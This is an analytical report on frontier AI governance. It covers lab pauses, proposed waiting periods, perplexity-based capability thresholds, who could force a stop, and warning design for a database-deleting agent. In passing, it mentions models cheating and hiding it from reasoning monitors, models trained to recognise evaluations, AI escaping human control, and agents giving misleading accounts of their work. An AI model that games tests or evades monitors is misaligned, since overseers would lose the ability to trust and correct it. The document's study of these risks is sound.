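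| General release | Paused the release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough | When the classifiers improve |

The hold on general release comes closest to a gate, because it ties the release to a named safeguard. But Amodei describes the required level only as the standard "that we believe more capable models require". The pretraining delay was a choice, and Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one lay behind it. He hopes to formalise the company's actions over time, but his essay presents them as first steps towards "voluntarily following" the rules he wants Congress to pass, which implies that no binding rule forced Anthropic to wait.

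The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blog admits that this makes Anthropic's account a little more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay probably happened, but it is impossible to check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway.

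Anthropic also released updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that new releases had continued in recent months. Amodei said the hold pushed back "some model launches", but he didn't specify in that passage which ones or by how long.

Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay. They were up about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and almost 16% at the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

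In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Nine months later it delayed a training run, although it was not far ahead of its rivals. So a company may stop without having promised to. It may also start again whenever it likes, because no promise sets the conditions for resuming.

### Checks that moved to earlier stages

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's stage reviews now rely on similar containment during research. Most of the September run's two and a half hours passed between the alert and the stop, so the 35-second stop in the company's new Control Room would have shortened the run only if somebody had given the command sooner.

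Before adopting a significant new training technique, Anthropic now checks whether the technique is safe and whether monitors can still follow the resulting model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, also describes highly restricted computing clusters that make the weights of the most sensitive models harder to steal. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving over 100 more. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

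Outside evaluators can see some of this work. CyberScoop lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture among those inside Anthropic. thezvi thinks these evaluators, like OpenAI's, lack an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

These changes address the stages where the incidents happened, but it is too early to know whether they work. A few months without a disclosed incident would be weak evidence that they do, because Google's case did not become public for about four months.

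### How much the gates deserve credit

When a developer held back its own model, it also chose the standard, judged the results and decided when to proceed. OpenAI was strict when it gave up GPT-6.1, but the same people could have interpreted the test results more leniently, and outsiders would have seen only an ordinary launch in October. With the Fable 5 directive, the government took the decision away from the developer but published no standard of its own.

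Companies also choose which cases outsiders hear about, as Microsoft does with the case studies of its ethics reviews. They have little reason to announce that a model came close to a threshold and passed. If a developer quietly raised a threshold to let a model through, the case wouldn't appear in any list of delays.

It is harder still to say what would have happened without the gates. GPT-6.1 never reached customers, so any harm it would have done is unknown. The limits on Astra's cyber functions may have prevented attacks, or attackers may have lacked the skill to use those functions. Mythos offers the best chance of an answer because its early users had the specific job of fixing security flaws. If they published which flaws they fixed before the public had a similar model, security researchers could check how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit. The delay would have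 helped to stop each attempt made against a patched system.

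## Waiting periods, shared thresholds and the cost of stopping alone

A developer that holds back its own model bears the losses from the delay alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They add that OpenAI keeps making such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals the same day. Both companies want rules that would hold their rivals back too. OpenAI's rule would depend on a model's capability, while the newest of Amodei's would depend on the time since its training ended.

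### Why it is hard to wait alone

In this invented example, two labs, A and B, have each finished a model. Each has to decide whether to wait for more safety work or go ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how much each lab values the outcome, counting both profit and safety.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
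| **A goes ahead** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by going ahead. A does better by going ahead in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both go ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The company with the database agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent stops until somebody presses a button, while a competitor's agent cleans up a database overnight, customers may well choose the competitor.

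A penalty of 2 for going ahead makes waiting the better choice whatever the other lab does. Going ahead then gets a lab 2 instead of 4 if the other lab waits, and −1 instead of 1 if the other goes ahead. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if it is certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. For the database agent, lawsuits could serve as the penalty. thezvi quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

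The other remedy is a mutual commitment, which both labs can verify, that each will wait as long as the other does. Neither can then expect to go ahead alone, so they choose between both waiting, which gives each lab 3, and both going ahead, which gives each lab 1.

The checks don't have to catch cheating immediately. Suppose the labs face this choice every month for a year, and the honest lab goes ahead as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. The cheating lab gets 1 more than it would have by waiting in each month before the discovery, and 2 less in each month after it. Cheating therefore leaves it better off over the year only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. This assumes that the honest lab can catch up. If a lead of a few months puts the cheating lab permanently ahead, even a quick discovery comes too late.

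The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better if evaluators inside each company can verify them. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, one of its four outside assessors, falls short of what a suspicious rival would want. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

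Amodei also concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals can agree to.

Anthropic had already offered in June to support a pause if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). This is the verified commitment from the example, but it doesn't specify who would start the negotiations. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and he named Elon Musk, not China, as someone who would never agree. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk then endorsed Amodei's September essay, as did Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Endorsing an essay is much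 easier than pausing, so Giansiracusa may still be right.

Some critics reject the whole calculation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports what its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

In the table, his view would make the outcome where both labs go ahead far worse, say −10 for each. If B goes ahead, A then does better to wait, because 0 is better than −10. But this holds only if A's stopping removes the danger. If B can cause the catastrophe by itself, A gets about −10 either way, and the case for stopping alone depends on whether it would persuade B or a government to act, a political question that the table doesn't cover.

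Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everybody else could. Howard argues that, by definition, the frontier then couldn't advance. But another lab could use that model to overtake the leader, and its new model would advance the frontier. The rule would probably do more to keep the labs level than to slow them all down. That may be what Howard wants, since he opposes slowing this research.

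### The proposed waiting periods

The proposals for a waiting period differ mainly in what the developer may not do while it waits.

Anthropic's version addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. When the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make its successors more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that staff may use it to improve safety and security from the start. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites as one reason for concern METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

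As of 30 November, the waiting period was still a plan. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will adopt, as an experiment," a short waiting period, which it might lengthen over time. Anthropic won't start pretraining its next generation of models before January, so the rule can't be tested on that generation until 2027.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. A lab in the two-lab example behaves the same way when nothing binds its rival.

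Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, quotes Hassabis's plan for developers to share models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before launch. Sharing would be voluntary until the assessment had proved effective. After that, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that shared its model a week before launch would apparently also comply.

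A waiting period could also start when a developer files a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with an auditor. The filing would settle the starting date, and the auditor would know exactly which model to test. Starting the period "after training" would be vaguer, because developers keep adjusting a model for months. The rule would have to specify which changes restart the waiting period, or a developer could file an early version and release a rather different one.

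Testing takes several weeks. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. A separate 2025 standard, AEF-1, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks actively evaluating it.

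Hassabis's 30-day period is just long enough for this if the developer uses all of it, but Anthropic's 14-day period contains only ten business days. Amodei argues that the short wait at least keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

### What the waits do to the pace of development

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 120 days and uses each model to help build the next. A waiting period lengthens the cycle as follows. The last column assumes that the lab can fill 45 days of the wait with necessary work that doesn't require the new model, such as preparing data or setting up computers.

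| Wait | Cycle with no overlap | Models per year | Cycle with 45 days of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 120 days |
| 14 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 2.7 | 120 days (no change) |
| 60 days | 180 days (50% longer) | 2.0 | 135 days (13% longer) |
| 90 days | 210 days (75% longer) | 1.7 | 165 days (38% longer) |

With enough overlap, Anthropic would lose no time by waiting. A review before release, such as Hassabis's, may not lengthen the cycle either, because the lab can start on the next model while the standards body examines the finished one.

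In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance. He looks at two future milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
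|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods during it. A short wait applied to every model adds up to a longer delay.

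Häggström's calculation is more favourable to Anthropic, but he is still appalled by the result. If six more generations of Claude remain before nobody can stop the process, and no progress happens during the waits, then waiting 14 days each time adds 84 days of delay. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. The wait Amodei wants in law might therefore provide the extra year on Häggström's assumptions, but it falls well short on Lifland's.

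Delaying only the public release could backfire. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against it unless the developer also delays development and internal use. As METR argued in 2025, much of the risk comes from models that a company stores or uses internally. If a developer withholds its best model from customers but uses it to build the next one, its models get further ahead of those outsiders can see and study. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this problem while it lasts, because it restricts the internal uses that matter most.

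### OpenAI's shared thresholds

A waiting period is the same length for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Altman and Brockman instead propose limits that depend on capability. Their two principles are that there should be evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer should have to show its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November.

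The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can catch a model's unsafe behaviour. OpenAI explains that a model that writes "I'll cheat here" in its reasoning before it cheats is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing this. The company chose this test because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

To measure capability, Pachocki proposes perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers give it text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually followed. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

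perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ is its probability for the second token given the first, and so on. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

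OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of this number, which AI researchers call the cross-entropy loss. The right-hand column of the next table shows the scores converted back.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
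| Expected next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This makes the limit hard to choose, because a developer can predict its next model's score without knowing what the model will be able to do.

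Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, partly because labs test on different text. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't use without permission. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap of 0.2 is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale.

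One solution is to divide the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that labs may need to report results this way. Microsoft could compare the models directly because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

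Perplexity also misses much of what developers do after pretraining. A model that reasons at length before it answers can solve far harder problems, but its perplexity stays the same. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Reasoning models would hardly have counted against a limit based only on perplexity, and a lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way. Altman and Brockman therefore want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

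Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model couldn't predict all text. As models get close to the lowest score, smaller improvements will mean larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become more dangerous to cross.

Perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power misses such gains, but perplexity captures those made in pretraining because it measures the result. Developers can also track perplexity from one model to the next, even before anyone can compare labs.

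The proposal offers a way to measure capability but no agreed limit, so it isn't a gate yet. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

Perplexity would be almost useless for the database agent, because the same model with the same score is harmless when its login key only allows reading. Monitorability would help more. The company could test how often its monitor detects from the agent's reasoning and commands that it is about to delete something outside its task.

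### Who could make a developer stop

| Arrangement | Who judges | What leads to a stop | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The US government | An imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | The government can block the release |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with independent technical experts | Failing its assessment | Voluntary at first, later a condition for entering the US market |
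| White House accord | Each company, with an outside auditor | Left to the company | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Undecided | Crossing a threshold without sufficient safeguards | Undecided |

Only the draft bill would let somebody outside the industry stop a release from the start. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or AI that has escaped human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill's limits for harm are far lower than those OpenAI's framework sets for severe harm. But the government would have to show that the danger was imminent, which is difficult for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If a wiped database cost a firm $200,000, the database agent would have to wipe the databases of more than 5,000 firms to reach the limit, and the damage would still have to fit one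 of the three categories.

The bill's reported wording concerns releases. Amodei writes in his essay that he wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well.

Hassabis bases his proposed body on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. Industry money would help the body hire people who understand AI models, since they could earn far more at a lab. It would also create the problem that company-funded ethics panels have, though less severely, because the fees would come from many competitors and no single company could shut the body down.

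A reader of Marcus's post raised another difficulty. If the body publishes its tests in advance, developers can train models to recognise them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests, but if it keeps them secret, a company that fails will suspect favouritism. The body could perhaps publish the standard in advance and each set of test tasks after using it.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its agreements with the four outside assessors as part of its commitments under it. But a voluntary accord can also give a company an easier promise to keep, and thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier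 and stronger pledge of employee-like access.

States could act without waiting for Congress, as California did with SB 53. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. A weak federal law that replaced the states' rules could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a much stricter proposal, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. President Trump supports none of these federal proposals. His administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, and Alberto quotes him as replying to the idea of slowing down that "whoever wins AI wins".

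### Who would lose from compulsory waits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, thinks such rules would protect the companies that proposed them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his argument that rules for labs with "armies of lawyers" let those labs write the rules and keep others out. But Amodei's framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, so Argil wouldn't have to wait. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier also slows the leader and helps its followers. The objection is stronger against the audits and risk reports, because a newcomer would have to start paying for them just as it became a serious competitor, while the incumbents already have the staff.

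Le Pogam also asks who would control the regulator, since Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The American government gave grounds for this worry in June, when it suspended Claude Fable 5 without publishing criteria. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. A deadline for giving reasons and a right of appeal would meet part of Le Pogam's objection, and both are easier to write into law than a good definition of unacceptable risk.

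Rivals abroad are a harder problem. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American lab waited 60 days in every cycle, with no overlap, and its Chinese rival didn't wait, the lead would shrink by up to 60 days with each model. At the full 60 days, a six-month lead would be gone after three models and a twelve-month lead after six. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips.

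Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead would last, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. The early signs aren't encouraging. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

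Waiting also delays whatever good the next model would do. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of a few months would lead to many deaths. The wait he proposes would do less harm than a ban on release, because doctors and scientists could use a new model while its developer was still barred from using it to build the next one.

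A waiting period can also pass without anyone learning anything. thezvi doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have "teeth", and thinks a company such as Meta or xAI could easily game a required risk report if it wanted to. He adds that Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually follows.

If the database company waited two weeks before turning on the delete function, its customers would be safer only if somebody used the time. On the first day, the company could give an outside tester the finished agent, a copied database and a list of vague instructions. She would try to make the agent empty the recovery bin. If she succeeded, the function would stay off until the company had fixed the fault and she had tried again.

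## How risk education can be built into an AI tool

Suppose the outside tester fails to empty the recovery bin, and the company turns on the database agent's delete function. People the company has never met now decide what the agent does. An employee of a car rental firm might type "clean up old accounts" and leave the agent to work unattended. In-workflow risk education is meant to show that employee, inside the tool, what could go wrong.

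A course or manual can contain the same information as a warning in the tool, but people have to remember it and recognise when it applies. Someone who learned not to let an agent delete the customer table may not realise that the instruction "clean up old accounts" carries the same risk. Cranor points out in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) that a warning may avoid this problem if it appears automatically whenever the software detects a hazard.

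Her paper on computer security treats warnings as a last resort. Early antivirus programs made the user decide what to do about every virus, while later ones mostly removed or isolated viruses automatically. Similarly, the company should build the recovery bin before it writes any notices about deletion. Notices are most useful when a decision depends on information the software can't get. For example, only the rental firm can say whether a dormant account belongs to a customer who hires a car every third summer.

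### Seven forms, in the order they act

| When | Form | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the function is available | Training or a test that unlocks it | The administrator deletes and restores records in a practice database. |
| At first use | A short explanation | One screen explains that the agent works on live records and how the recovery bin works. |
| Before a job starts | Review of the whole plan | The user sees every step and can remove any of them. |
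| Just before a risky step | Warning | A banner states that the next step deletes accounts with future bookings. |
| At the risky step | Approval prompt that states the consequence | The user allows or refuses the deletion of 412 accounts. |
| After the user chooses to go ahead | Forced pause or typed confirmation | The user waits ten seconds or types the number of accounts. |
| After the job | Feedback after a near miss | The user learns that a colleague had to restore 37 of the accounts. |

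People have time to think when risk education comes early, but no specific danger has appeared yet. Later forms can name the exact records involved, but they interrupt people who want to finish a job.

A plan review can also reveal a danger that no single prompt would show. Suppose the agent plans to move old accounts to an archive and later empty the archive to save space. A user asked about each step separately might reasonably approve both, without realizing that together they delete the accounts.

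The forms also differ in how easily a user can ignore them. Cranor places messages on a scale from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, where work stops until the user responds. A small "can delete" label beside the agent's name would be passive. It would take none of the user's time, but many users would never look at it.

### Four links between a notice and a changed decision

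A warning prevents harm only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. A post in Communications of the ACM describes the Communication-Human Information Processing model, which comes from research on warnings and has roughly these four steps.

Suppose 1,000 users are about to make a dangerous deletion, and the tool shows each of them a notice. In this invented example, 60% notice it, 70% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it applies to them, and 60% of those act on it:

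0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.176

Of 1,000 users, 600 remain after the first step, 420 after the second, 294 after the third and 176 after the fourth. Fewer than 18% of users therefore change course, although no single step seems to lose an especially large share.

Raising just one of the four rates helps less than a designer might hope. If a bigger notice raised the first rate from 60% to 90%, only about 26% of users would change course. For half of users to change course, all four rates would have to reach about 84%.

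Acting is a separate link because people can believe a warning without knowing what to do about it. Cranor therefore recommends that a warning include specific instructions for avoiding the hazard. A button that archives the old accounts would help the employee in a way that "be careful" would not.

### Why people stop checking

Habituation is the fading of attention to a signal that is repeated often and seldom matters. Researchers interviewed for Campus Technology's *Research* (2014) were using brain scans to study how the brain's response to security warnings changes with repetition. Even careful users can habituate, because after 200 prompts that meant nothing, it is fairly sensible to guess that the next one won't matter either.

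Suppose the database agent asks for approval before every change, about 20 times a day or 5,000 times in a working year. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a user who approves them all without reading is right 99.8% of the time. A dangerous prompt appears once every 25 working days on average, and on the days between, approving without reading gets the work done sooner.

The company could instead show a prompt only before large or permanent deletions. The next table compares the two designs over a year. It assumes that anyone who reads a prompt properly spends 30 seconds on it and always recognizes the danger, and that people read a larger share of prompts when they see fewer.

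| | Prompt before every change | Prompt before large or permanent deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 10 (0.2%) | 9 (9%) |
| Time needed to read them all | 42 hours | 50 minutes |
| Share the user actually reads | 5% | 60% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 0.5 | 5.4 |

The second design lets one dangerous action through without any prompt, but it still catches far more of them than the first. This result depends on the invented reading rates. Cranor also warns that frequent interruptions over small risks may teach people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones.

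Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own check, can affect somebody who has never seen the prompt before. If the agent reports that it has "verified 412 inactive accounts", the user may see no reason to open the list. Changing the prompt's colour or layout might counter habituation for a while, but it wouldn't make this user more suspicious of the agent.

Showing evidence that doesn't come from the agent would help more, because an agent that has misunderstood the job will probably write a misleading warning. Ordinary software could count how many of the 412 accounts have a future booking and put the number in the prompt.

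Cognitive forcing makes the user think before seeing or accepting an answer. Before showing the agent's count, the tool could ask the employee roughly how many accounts the cleanup should remove. An employee who expected about 50 and then sees 412 has a reason to look at the list. Requiring the employee to type "DELETE" forces much less thought, because people can do it without knowing what they are deleting.

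### Two versions of the same notice

The ethics panel required an approval prompt whenever an instruction is vague or the agent is about to delete more than 100 records. "Clean up old accounts" meets both conditions here. The agent has taken "old" to mean no completed rental in the past two years. A vague notice might read:

> This action may affect your data. AI can make mistakes. Do you want to continue?
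>
> **[OK]** **[Cancel]**

A specific one might read:

> The agent is about to delete 412 customer accounts from your live booking database. 37 of these customers have a car booked in the next 30 days.
>
> You can restore the accounts for 30 days. After that, nobody can.
>
> Safer: archive the accounts. This hides them from the daily list and deletes nothing.
>
> **[Archive 412 accounts]** **[Show the 37 customers]** **[Delete 412 accounts]**

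| Link | Vague notice | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It looks the same every time. | The numbers change, which helps a little. |
| Understand | "Affect your data" could mean anything from a corrected spelling to an empty database. | It names the records, the database and the time limit for restoring them. |
| Believe | "AI can make mistakes" is true of every job, so it says nothing about this one. | The user can open the list of 37 customers and check. |
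| Act | The only alternative is to abandon the job. | Archiving gets the old accounts out of the way with one click. |

The specific wording helps most with getting users to understand the message, believe it and act on it. If it raised understanding and belief to 85% each and action to 80%, with noticing still at 60%, about 35% of users would change course, roughly twice as many as before. Even perfect wording couldn't change the behavior of more than 60% of users, because the other 40% never notice the message. To reach them, the company has to show fewer prompts or make this one harder to dismiss.

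The specific notice also takes more work to build. The software has to know what the agent is about to do, find the affected bookings and offer an alternative that works. The company also has to build a recovery bin before it can truthfully promise one in a notice.

### Proposals for better delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) set out a framework for handing tasks to AI agents. They argue that users need both training and carefully designed interfaces to communicate reliably with an agent, judge what it can do and recognise how it fails. They also want professions or institutions to set rules on which tasks people may delegate. For example, a rental firm might let counter staff ask the agent to correct a booking but not to delete a customer's record.

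They propose consent screens inside the tool that show an agent's reputation, autonomy, capabilities and permissions. They would also require explicit confirmation before any high-consequence or irreversible action, such as deleting a database. To keep people engaged, they suggest that human experts write down the reasons for a judgement or carry out a "pre-mortem", imagining in advance how the task could fail.

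These measures add "cognitive friction", but too much of it leads to "alarm fatigue". The proposal would therefore let a task run without friction if it has either low criticality or low uncertainty. Read literally, this rule would let an agent delete a whole database without slowing down if it was confident but wrong, because its uncertainty would be low. The proposal's separate rule on irreversible actions prevents this, so a developer who adopts the friction rule needs to adopt both.

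Like the ethics panel, they worry that people who delegate routine work will lose their skills, so they would give people some tasks purely for practice, even if an agent could do them. An employee who hasn't looked at a customer account for a year may not see what is wrong with a list of 412 accounts.

In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes showing users how reliable a model is for the kind of task they are about to hand over. The method uses past cases in which people compared two models' answers to the same prompt. It groups the prompts by meaning into 30 task types, then calculates how often each model won and how often people called a tie within each type.

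When a user makes a new request, the system shows the predicted task type, which the user can correct. It then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a set limit, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a check by a second model. Before running the task, it explains its choice of model and approach to the user and records the decision.

In a hypothetical case, people call a tie in 350 of 1,000 comparisons of requests like "clean up old accounts". If the limit is 30%, this 35% tie rate would trigger a question, perhaps about what "old" means, that could prevent the accident.

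But a tie rate is a weak indicator of danger. People may call a tie because both answers were good, and two models can give the same instructions for deleting a table that nobody should delete. Gu describes the tie rate as a sign of disagreement or ambiguity, not a true measure of difficulty. For the database agent, the company would have to add a second trigger based on whether anyone can undo the action.

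Neither proposal comes with evidence that it changes what users do. Tomašev and colleagues argue for the design of their framework but report no experiment. Gu tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of such comparisons, and found that knowing the task type improved predictions of which answer people would prefer. That supports sorting tasks by type, but nobody in the test had to decide whether to trust an agent.

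### What developers do now

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for users. The developers described several protections that inform users or give them control:

- Seven limited their agent's autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise its actions. One agent needs confirmation before it runs a function that deletes a policy, and another lets users change its plan for a customer support case.
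- Thirteen made the agent's behaviour more visible through records of its steps, notices, explanations or links to its sources.
- Six helped users say what they wanted, for example with sample requests or software that turns a vague request into a sequence of steps.

Some developers also made their agent's actions reversible, though two pointed out that this isn't always possible. Nobody described feedback after a near miss, or a test that users must pass before switching on a function. The figures are the number of people who mentioned each practice, so they don't measure how common it is in the industry. All the developers worked for one company and had experience of addressing these risks, which may make the practices look more widespread than they are.

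One developer who had used a disclaimer about possible errors called it "a crappy solution" and said "it's easy to put a disclaimer". The vague notice above is about as good as that disclaimer. A developer under time pressure can write the vague notice in a minute, while the specific one may take weeks.

### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

European law requires some education of users, but less than it used to. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025). DLA Piper's *EU AI Act Update* (2025) notes that these others include freelancers.

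The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed into law on 8 July 2026, replaced that article. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's knowledge and experience, the context of use, and the people the system will be used on. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

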